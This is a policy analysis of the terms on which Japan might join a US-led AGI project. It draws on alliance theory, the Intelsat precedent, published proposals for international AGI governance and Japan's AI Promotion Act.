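# Japan's balance between US alliance integration and domestic AI capacity

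## What an American AGI project would be and what a junior role in it means

Japan, a treaty ally of the United States, relies on American forces for its defence and on American companies for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its government is also spending trillions of yen on Japanese chips, data centres and models. These two policies are compatible while American companies sell AI to Japanese customers much as they sell other software. They would be less compatible if the US government took charge of the effort to build far more capable systems and set conditions for allies to join. Japan would then have to decide what it would offer in order to join, and how little control it would accept.

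Washington is not known to have made Japan any such offer, so the question of what terms Tokyo would accept is hypothetical.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. An American AGI project is any effort to build such AI that the US government runs, funds or controls access to, whether government agencies or companies do the work. The definition is broad because a foreign government that loses access to a model has much the same problem whoever owns the data centre.

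Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Newsday lists the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of "frontier labs". US policy also uses "frontier" more narrowly. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 deals with "covered frontier models", which The Washington Times (2026) explained as models that meet a certain threshold of advanced cyber capability.

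Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. A country may have enough to run a model for its own ministries and companies but far too little to train one, in which case it depends on whoever will supply the model.

An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before providing a technology to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls that matter most for AI. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to access advanced chips that American law bars them from importing. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, or in other countries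 under a US arms embargo, now need a licence for the chips they use. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, a list that does not include Japan.

The ordinary idea of an export covers goods such as chips, but it fits poorly when a customer uses a model over the internet, because the model never leaves the supplier's computers. BIS had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the industry relied on advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department departed from that view in an order to Anthropic in June 2026. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. A bill to give BIS explicit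 power over remote access was before Congress at the time, which suggests that some legislators doubted it already had that power.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and American agencies now write "super intelligence" instead. The new term can mislead because specialists use "superintelligence" for systems well beyond human ability, a step past AGI. The order only renames existing technology and doesn't set up a project to build anything.

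### Three forms the project could take

In a state-run programme, the government would pay for the compute, employ or contract the researchers and decide who sees the results. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An ally would join through an agreement between governments, and its staff would probably need security clearances.

In the second form, private laboratories raise the money, train the models and sell access to them. The government decides which foreigners may buy that access, through licences, agreements with the companies or informal pressure. An ally must then satisfy both a supplier with commercial interests and a government with strategic ones, and a contract with the supplier does not protect it from the government's restrictions.

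A US-led multilateral body would have a founding agreement among its member states and rules on who pays, who votes and who may use the models. Researchers have published designs for allied participation of this kind. A project could also combine forms, for example if Washington took over the most sensitive work at private laboratories and left ordinary sales to the companies.

The position in December 2026 is closest to a loose version of the private form with state control. Private companies build the frontier models, and the government's formal role in their release depends on the companies' consent. The June executive order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also rules out reading this review as a licensing requirement,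 as The Washington Times noted. At the end of September the White House added an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

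The government still has considerable power under voluntary arrangements like these. In June, the same month as the order to Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). This leaves allies in an awkward position, because Washington has shown that it will close foreign access to a model at short notice but is not known to have published any general standard for when it would do so again.

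The US government has taken some steps towards a state-run programme, though not one to build AGI. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads and which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that officials compare the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The two are structured quite differently. Universities lead 168 of the Genesis projects and national laboratories lead 87, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. If $5 billion were split evenly, each project would get about $18 million, which is a sizeable research grant but far too little to train a frontier model.

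Part-ownership would be another route to state control. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump spoke in June 2026 of making the public partners in the AI companies. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and had proposed that its rivals do the same. Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, said it could not immediately verify the report. Even if the deal went through, a 5 per cent stake would not by itself let the government direct a company's research.

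On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan found that it had neither statutory authority nor a budget, so it is less of a state project than it sounds.

No official move towards a multilateral AGI body is publicly known. All the signatories of the September accord were American, and Stan notes that nobody asked a European company to sign. The United States has started a group of partner countries called Pax Silica, but it deals with AI supply chains and does not build models.

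### Five questions about a junior role

A junior role means taking part in the project without the power to direct it. Very different deals fit this definition, and five questions distinguish them.

| Question | Weak terms for Japan | Strong terms for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| What does Japan contribute? | Money and goods it could not withdraw later | Inputs the project needs continuously and cannot easily replace |
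| What access does it get? | Use of older models, which Washington can stop at will | Use of the best models, with a copy running in Japan |
| What share of the building work does it do? | Supplying parts and sites | Japanese researchers training the models |
| What voice does it have? | News of decisions after Washington has made them | A vote, or a veto over some decisions |
| How can it leave? | Departure with nothing | Notice on agreed terms, keeping models and know-how |

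Japan's contribution comes first because it shapes the bargaining over the rest. *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, lists what allies such as Japan can bring: advanced AI of their own, control of key inputs to the AI supply chain, a market they can open or close, influence over technical standards, and ties with third countries. The paper argues from American interests, so it is much more useful for understanding why Washington might want Japan in the project than what Japan would ask for in return.

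The value of access depends on both the quality of the model and the security of the right to use it. A supplier can quickly cut off a customer who uses a model over the internet, but a customer who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, can keep running it on its own machines after a dispute. Washington would have good reason to refuse a partner the weights of its best system, since a thief or a spy could copy them. Japan's record on secrecy therefore matters. It introduced a national system of security clearances only in May 2025, and *Deepening Strategic Alignment*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes continuing concern about the Japanese government's ability to protect sensitive information.

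Japan's share of the building work matters because people who have trained a large model know how to train another, and Japanese staff would bring that knowledge home. If Japan supplied only materials and electricity, it might get excellent models for years without becoming any better able to make one itself.

Voice is a formal say in the project's decisions, ranging from consultation to a vote or a veto. How much Japan could have depends heavily on the project's form. A multilateral body has a council where members can sit. Private laboratories under American export law have no such council, so an ally could only lobby the Commerce Department or the companies. Voice is also separate from access, so Japan might get a vote on safety rules but only poor models, or the best models without a vote.

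The terms of exit determine how far Japan can rely on the other four answers. A right to leave would be worth little if Japan had let its own laboratories run down after joining. The United States might also withdraw, or expel a partner.

### Japan's starting point

The alliance rests on the Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security, which the two governments signed in January 1960. The United States agrees to act if anyone attacks territory under Japanese administration, and Japan allows American forces to use bases in the country. Japan has no matching duty to defend American territory. Either government has been able to end the treaty with a year's notice since 1970, but neither has done so. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on the American "nuclear umbrella", the promise that US nuclear forces help to deter attacks on it. The CSIS brief, which a Japanese government grant funded,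 records that the Trump administration has repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to defend Japan with the full range of American capabilities, including nuclear ones.

Japan needs that commitment above all because of China, which its 2022 National Security Strategy called its greatest strategic challenge. The strategy also cited North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, brought the target of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence forward to 2026 and planned to revise the country's three main strategy documents by the end of that year. The 2026 US defence strategy sets a higher standard of 5 per cent for all allies. CSIS also reports that the United States moved military assets from the Indo-Pacific to the Middle East during the conflict with Iran, and that American strategy now treats allies strictly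 in terms of burden sharing. Japan thus has strong reasons to stay close to Washington, which would push it towards joining an American project. But it also has some reason to wonder how dependable Washington will be, which would push it to ask for terms that survive a change in American policy.

The imbalance between Japan and the United States is greater in AI than in defence. Japan has substantial armed forces, but no Japanese laboratory works at the frontier. RAND's mention of "advanced AI" among the assets of allies like Japan is fair in a limited sense, since a country can have good engineers and useful models without having one of the best models in the world. Japan's outside option, if it stayed out of an American project, would be to build its own models, form a coalition with other states, or buy or download models. None of these would necessarily match what the project produced.

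### Reasoning without an offer

The Japanese government would probably join if it judged the terms better than its outside option. There is no evidence about what the terms would be, but public spending on chips, computing power and Japanese models helps indicate how good the outside option is and how much the government will pay to improve it. Laws, agreements with Washington, earlier joint projects and the government's conduct when it lost access to an American model help indicate which of the five questions it cares about most.

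These kinds of evidence deserve different weight. A government can easily make a declaration, and may do so only to please its partners. Spending is better evidence, though a subsidy for a chip factory may owe as much to jobs and regional politics as to a wish for independence from the United States. Past bargains that Japan struck or refused are better still because they involved a real choice, but the technology and the balance of power were different then. The inference is strongest where different kinds of evidence agree. If Tokyo has paid for secure access in one field, bargained for it in another and protested its loss in a third, it would very likely ask for such access again.

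## Proposals for allied participation and the theory of unequal alliances

Japan and the United States already have an unequal alliance, and political scientists have long studied how the weaker partner in such alliances behaves. Their theory helps explain what Japan would worry about in an American AGI project. It also offers a way to judge the published designs for allied participation, which range from a small vote in a US-led body to a coalition that excludes the United States.

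### Abandonment and entrapment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the standard account of what allies fear in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). One fear is abandonment, in which a partner breaks the treaty, changes sides or fails to help in a crisis. The other is entrapment, in which a partner drags its ally into a conflict over interests the ally does not share, or shares only in part.

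Snyder's main point was that easing one fear tends to worsen the other. An ally that worries about abandonment can promise firmer support, but its partner may then take more risks because it expects help. If the ally keeps its distance to avoid entrapment, its partner has less reason to stay loyal. Snyder thought abandonment was a fairly small danger in Cold War alliances because each superpower had its own reasons to defend its allies. That argument applies poorly to AI. Washington has a strategic interest in keeping Japan out of China's control, but no equally strong interest in supplying Japanese ministries with the best models.

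Abandonment would also look different in AI. Japan would find out only in a war whether the United States will defend it, but Washington can cut off a model at any time, as it did in June 2026. It can also restrict access partially, for example by giving allies an older model or making them wait for a new one. Broader relations give Tokyo some reason to worry. CSIS's *Japan's Response to Trump 2.0* (2025) describes how a friendly first summit between Trump and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba gave way to months of difficult tariff talks.

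Entrapment in an AGI project would probably begin with China policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that an ally such as Japan can express growing concern about China's behaviour without adopting Washington's preferred strategy. America's AI partners may face pressure to do both. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025), a RAND paper, recommended that Washington and Seoul keep Chinese AI firms out of their markets, restrict China's access to advanced AI inputs, tighten security at universities and laboratories, and cooperate more on military AI. These recommendations were written for South Korea, so they are only a rough guide to what Washington might ask of Tokyo. But similar demands would expose Japanese companies to Chinese retaliation. If the project had military uses, data centres in Japan could also become targets in a war that Japan had not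 chosen.

Japanese models and computing power would ease the trade-off that Snyder described. Japan would lose less if Washington cut it off and could more easily refuse a demand it disliked, without having to promise Washington more. But building them would be expensive, and American officials might see Japan as a future rival.

### An illustration of the bargain

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Japan should join if

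pV + (1 − p)L − C > O

where p is the chance that access lasts and V is the value of lasting access. L is what Japan has left if Washington cuts the access off, so the fear of abandonment concerns both p and L. C is the cost of joining, which includes money and any unwelcome commitments on China, and so covers entrapment. O is the value of the outside option, after its own costs. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of lasting access that Japan should accept:

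p > (O + C − L) / (V − L)

The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

| Invented case | V | L | C | O | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little domestic capacity | 100 | 10 | 15 | 50 | 0.61 |
| More domestic capacity | 100 | 35 | 20 | 50 | 0.54 |
| The same capacity at a higher cost | 100 | 35 | 25 | 50 | 0.62 |
| More capacity, which also improves the outside option | 100 | 35 | 20 | 60 | 0.69 |

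With little domestic capacity, the threshold is 55 divided by 90, so Japan should join only if it thinks access has more than a 61 per cent chance of lasting. If it keeps its own laboratories running as a member, what it has left after a cut-off rises to 35 and the cost of joining rises to 20. The threshold then falls to 54 per cent, and a government with less faith in Washington could reasonably join. But if the laboratories push the cost up to 25, the threshold is 62 per cent, so they make joining slightly harder to justify than it was without them.

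In the last row, the same laboratories also make staying out more attractive, and the threshold rises to 0.69. Japan is then harder to satisfy, which gives it more bargaining power. Suppose Tokyo puts the chance of lasting access at 0.7. With little domestic capacity, joining is worth 58 and staying out is worth 50, so Washington could demand up to 8 more in money or commitments before Japan refused. In the last row, joining is worth 60.5 and staying out is worth 60, so Washington could demand only 0.5 more. To get more than that, it would have to offer Japan better terms.

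The formula assumes that access either lasts or ends, but access may also get gradually worse. It also treats the chance of a cut-off as fixed, though this may depend on Japan's own capacity. A threat has less force against a country that can manage alone, but Washington may be quicker to exclude a partner it regards as a competitor. Finally, the formula averages gains and losses, while a government that fears a sudden loss of AI in its hospitals or armed forces might refuse a gamble that looks good on average.

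Theory also can't show how much weight a particular Japanese cabinet would give each consideration. Industry officials may care most about Japanese laboratories, defence officials about access, and exporters about trade with China. A prime minister might also decide in a hurry, or to maintain good relations with a particular US president. Snyder's account has a similar weakness because it identifies two fears without predicting which will prevail, so almost any decision can seem to fit it afterwards. Only the Japanese government's conduct can show how it weighs the two fears.

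### Intelsat and the value of a small vote

The most detailed precedent for giving allies a vote is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat). *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, proposes it as a model. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Comsat, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system.

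Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the founders set from estimates of international telephone traffic. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Japan 2.0. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, but *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a legal note, confirms the treaty's figure. The founders expected the system to cost $200 million, so Japan's share was about $4 million.

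For that sum, Japan got a seat on the governing committee, which was open to any member with at least 1.5 per cent. The United States could win ordinary votes alone, but on fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, it needed at least 12.5 percentage points of support from other members. Japan, Canada and Australia together held only 8.5 points, so the United States also had to win over some Europeans. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, however, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then overrule a united Europe if Japan, Canada and Australia all agreed.

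Japan's 2 per cent could therefore have been decisive. This was partly by American design, since Washington had insisted on including the three countries as a counterweight to Europe, according to Forethought. Japan's share could have been decisive only at the start, because every founder's share shrank as new members joined. The committee also made most decisions unanimously, so the voting rules probably mattered more as a background threat than in actual votes.

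Japan's share of the work was less secure. Under the treaty, the managers were to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs. They could also use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the rule did not cover rockets. An AGI agreement could set a similar limit by sharing finished models but not the methods for training them. An Intelsat member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

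The 1964 terms were also temporary. The United States agreed to renegotiate later in exchange for a quick agreement that favoured it. In the later talks, Japan and Australia jointly proposed a compromise that became the basis for the draft of the permanent agreements. When these took effect in 1973, they capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began to move management away from Comsat. Japan thus gained by accepting a weak position first and bargaining again later. This worked because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought recognises that an American lead in AGI might grow instead, in which case Washington would have less reason to promise a renegotiation, and Japan would have less bargaining power if one took place.

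One objection is that Washington may not need partners. It did not need much from them in the 1960s either. It had the satellite technology, and Comsat's first share sale raised $200 million. The Kennedy administration wanted an international system mainly as a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It did need other countries to build or at least allow ground stations, but providing an AI model over the internet requires nothing comparable.

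Forethought replies that the United States depends more heavily on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Japan has a similar though less exclusive claim through its semiconductor materials and production equipment. Forethought acknowledges that this dependence could end once the United States has its own chip industry or enough chips. Japan's bargaining position may therefore weaken if it waits. Another difficulty is that Washington will hesitate to share a technology with military uses such as cyberattacks and weapons research. Forethought suggests limiting membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which would exclude Japan.

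### A founding seat for Japan

A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), names Japan as a founding member. The other founders would be the Five Eyes countries and the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany, which, like Japan, were chosen for their importance to the semiconductor supply chain. Forethought describes the note as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the accompanying draft treaty gives a rough idea of what Japan would get.

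The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. If the eight divided this equally, Japan would have just under 2 per cent, almost exactly its share in 1964. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision, but Japan alone could not.

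Japan's access would be fairly good, since members could buy advanced chips and half of the project's computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States. In exchange, members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. The project would hire one or more companies to build its models, probably American ones, since the note's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

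This restriction would weaken Japan's protection against a cut-off. In the first invented case above, Japan would have 10 left if it lost access. If the restriction reduced that to zero, the chance of lasting access would have to exceed 0.65 instead of 0.61. Japan has no frontier model to give up, so it would lose little at first, but over time its laboratories would lose the option of catching up.

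Japan would also have to consider whether an American promise would outlast the president who made it. A later president could withdraw from the agreement or ignore it, and Japan could do little if the best models were running in American data centres. Forethought proposes technical safeguards against this. Leaders of all the founding countries would have kill switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and distribute the pieces, so that nobody could reassemble them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

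These safeguards would make it harder for the United States to seize the project for itself, but they would only let Japan stop the project, without guaranteeing that Japan could keep using it. Being able to shut down a data centre in Texas would not restore service to a Japanese hospital that had lost its AI. Forethought also proposes splitting the weights only if that proves technically feasible. To ensure continuity of service, Japan would need a working copy on its own territory, which is a harder concession to obtain.

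It is also unclear why Washington would accept so many constraints. Forethought lists shared costs, foreign talent and a more secure chip supply among the attractions. It also considers threats by supplier countries, such as withholding chipmaking equipment or selling it to China. It admits that many of these demands are far outside what is likely today, but thinks they would become more realistic if governments came to believe AGI was close. Japan would find such threats especially hard to make while it relies on American forces for its defence.

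Safety testing might give Japan a more modest role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national rules and international safeguards with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Under this plan, government safety institutes, including Japan's, would do much of the testing of frontier systems. Japan could do this work without training the models itself, and its testers would learn a good deal about them. The rules would determine whether the testers could delay a release.

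### Access without a vote

The American proposals closest to actual policy offer allies access or cooperation but no formal vote. In a 2025 paper, RAND urges the United States to work closely with Japan on advanced AI to keep China from dominating the technology. A partnership on that basis would last as long as Washington thought Japan useful against China. It would protect Japan less well if Washington and Beijing reached a settlement, or if Tokyo wanted a milder China policy than Washington did.

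In June 2026, while the order to Anthropic was in force, G7 leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreign users, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). At a lunch the next day, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Canada's prime minister agreed that the United States could lead one, but the meeting produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

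Takaichi attended the lunch. The summary of her remarks in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) covers trustworthy AI, the cybersecurity of banks and power grids, and Japanese investment in AI for manufacturing, but does not mention a US-led coalition or terms of access. The omission is weak evidence about her views, since such summaries often leave out sensitive subjects, but it leaves Japan with no public position from that meeting that Washington could hold it to.

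By August, the US government had drawn up a framework for reviewing frontier models and a list of trusted partners who would get early access to them. It did not plan to publish the framework, and the public does not know who is on the list, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). A government that has never seen the criteria cannot easily appeal its removal from such a list.

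Such an arrangement might still suit Japan because it would require little in return. Suppose Japan could join and keep its entire outside option. In the invented example, it would then have 50 left after a cut-off, the same as if it had never joined. If joining cost only 5, access would need just a 10 per cent chance of lasting to be worthwhile. Japan can therefore accept insecure access as long as it doesn't run down its own laboratories or let essential services depend on a single American supplier. The danger is that it would gradually do both because the American models were better.

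Washington has offered more formal cooperation in scientific research. Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission under a $1 billion agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that in October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use AI for scientific discovery and give researchers more access to advanced computing. Both initiatives concern the use of AI in science, which Washington can share much more easily than control over the most capable models.

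### A coalition of middle powers

Japan might avoid a junior role by taking a larger one in a weaker group. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that Japan, South Korea, European countries and others should build their own framework. They would pool resources for work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, and share computing power, while each country kept control over how it used the results. Members would receive rights to the shared technology in return for their contributions. Major spending would need a supermajority, so that no single country could dominate.

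Japan would be at the centre of this coalition. Brookings suggests starting with a joint project around Noetra, a Japanese initiative to develop models for robots and industry. The coalition would sell to operators of hospitals, power grids, railways and similar services, and would not try to match the United States in general-purpose AI. These customers care about which country's laws govern a system and will pay more for one they can control. Japan would have a much larger say than the 2 per cent in the Intelsat designs, but over less capable models.

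Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that a group of "bridge powers" could reach the frontier, and perhaps move past it, by sharing the expensive early stage of training and concentrating on research that does not depend on scale. This would be difficult because, according to Paris Peace Forum's summary of the *Blueprint* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The plan would need a research breakthrough that American companies did not make first or quickly copy, so the more limited aims of the Brookings proposal seem more realistic.

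Even those aims may take too long. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Noetra plans a model that handles many kinds of data for around fiscal 2028 and one for robots around fiscal 2030. If an American project produced AGI before then, the coalition would have little to offer in its place. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* notes that the United States might also set the standard for rules before the middle powers do.

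The coalition would not be fully independent of Washington either. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which remain subject to American law. Brookings expects the United States might respond to a coalition with licence conditions on chips or pressure through defence ties. According to a draft State Department letter that became public in August, members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group to which Japan belongs, cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The letter's immediate target seems to be a rival Chinese organisation, and it is not clear that Washington sent it. But the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of American allies, and applying it that way would make Japan's outside option harder to pursue.

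Some writers doubt that Japan needs to help build frontier models. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If they are right, Japan should bargain hard for reliable access and spend little on a share of the development work. Their advice depends on continued access, though, and a country that has rebuilt its economy around foreign models has more to lose if that access is cut off.

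Others favour smaller groups, which could act faster than a broad coalition. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends that countries with complementary strengths form partnerships instead of pursuing full independence. The Strategist's *Japan and Australia are perfect partners in the world of AI* argues for one such partnership and treats the United States as a continuing partner of both countries.

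A coalition could also be a step towards joining the American project. Under Forethought's 2026 proposal, a small group of democracies would agree among themselves first and then negotiate with Washington together, which would give them more bargaining power. European governments did the same over Intelsat. They also considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but dropped the idea when they realised their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best terms they could get. Japan and its partners would have the same problem if they went to Washington without working AI models of their own.

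## The AI Promotion Act and the government's stated aims

Japanese law makes it a national objective to keep AI research and development in the country. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act and the plans that followed are the fullest public account of what the government wants from AI and what it can do about models made abroad.

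### What the Act provides

The Act has 28 articles, most of which assign tasks to the government rather than set rules for companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* classes it as a "fundamental law", a Japanese type of statute that sets principles and leaves the detail to later plans and guidelines. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), defines AI by its function, as technology that can substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement. It sets no threshold for size or capability, so the Act treats a shop's chatbot and a frontier model alike.

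Under the principles in Article 3, policy must aim to keep the ability to research and develop AI in Japan and to make Japanese industry more competitive, partly because AI matters for national security. Policy must also cover every stage from basic research to daily use, and promote transparency to prevent crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Japan should also try to lead international cooperation on AI. The article does not rank these aims, although domestic capacity and international cooperation could conflict. For example, Forethought's draft treaty would make members seek approval for very large training runs. The Act would not stop the Japanese government from agreeing to that, but ministers would have to explain how it fitted an objective the Diet had written into law.

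Under Article 12, the government must expand large computing facilities and data sets and open them to researchers and companies. Article 13 requires guidelines in line with international norms, and the government adopted these guidelines in December 2025. Under Article 16, the government is to study AI trends and analyse cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". Article 17 requires it to take an active part in writing international rules. None of these articles specifies a sum of money or a deadline.

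Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approves and can change without a vote in the Diet. Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, which drafts the plan and coordinates policy. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all the other ministers are members. An American offer would concern the foreign, defence, industry and finance ministries, so the headquarters would be a natural place for them to agree on a position. But the Act gives the headquarters no role in negotiating with other governments.

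### A duty without a penalty

Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or supplies AI products, or uses AI in business. In the official translation, these businesses "must cooperate" with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a weaker duty to "endeavor to cooperate", but it relied on a machine translation. The stricter wording appears to be deliberate, since under the Act universities need only endeavour to cooperate.

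The difference has little practical effect because the Act contains no fines or other penalties. South Korea's AI law allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), and the European Union's allows up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Japan may be able to name offenders publicly instead. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese press reports that the government would probably have this power in serious cases. The Act does not mention naming offenders, so the government would presumably rely on the "other necessary measures" in Article 16. Bad publicity could hurt a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, but a developer with no office or major customers in Japan could ignore it.

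### The turn away from stricter rules

In early 2024, Japan seemed to be heading for a tougher law. A February concept paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and a May white paper from the Cabinet Office both recommended new rules for large foundation models, according to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. But the LDP's April white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), proposed relying on voluntary action, supported by guidelines and the minimum necessary binding law.

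By February 2025, the plan to single out large models had been dropped. An expert group under the Cabinet Office recommended relying on existing laws for each sector and on voluntary measures by companies. It also proposed a new law, without legal sanctions, to create a central policy body and help the government collect information about serious incidents. The Act largely follows this design.

CSIS gives both foreign and domestic reasons for the change. Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, and European leaders were worried that their own rules would hold back innovation. In Japan, the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation harder to pass. Tokyo clearly pays attention to American regulation, but with so many causes, it is impossible to say how much Trump's repeal mattered.

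Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, told the Diet that the new law would let the government give guidance first and take stronger measures if that failed. The Act provides for guidance but doesn't specify any stronger measures.

### A dangerous model on the Japanese market

If a foreign company offered Japanese customers a frontier model with easily bypassed safeguards that could find and exploit weaknesses in banking software, the AI Promotion Act would give the government a reason to investigate and a channel for complaints. Other laws would provide some firmer powers, but only over particular uses of the model.

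| What Tokyo could do | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for information | Articles 7 and 25 of the AI Promotion Act | No penalty for refusing |
| Give guidance or name the company | Article 16 | Depends on the company's concern for its reputation |
| Stop ministries from using the model | The government's control of its own systems | Private users can continue |
| Keep the model out of essential systems | Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 | Covers only designated operators and equipment |
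| Order changes to the handling of personal data | Personal information law | Does not cover dangerous capabilities as such |
| Prosecute people who attack computers | Criminal law | Mainly reaches the attacker, usually after the harm |
| Ban or suspend the model for everyone | No general power in the AI Promotion Act | Would probably need new legislation |

The 2022 economic security law is probably the strongest of these. Designated companies in fields such as electricity, finance and telecommunications must notify the government before installing certain critical equipment, including software. Ministers can recommend changes and, if the company refuses, order them. But the law is meant to prevent sabotage from abroad and would not stop an ordinary business or a criminal from subscribing to the model.

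In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted a man who had used generative AI to create a computer virus. Prosecuting the supplier of a general-purpose model would be much harder, because the supplier could say that it had no criminal purpose and that most customers used the product lawfully.

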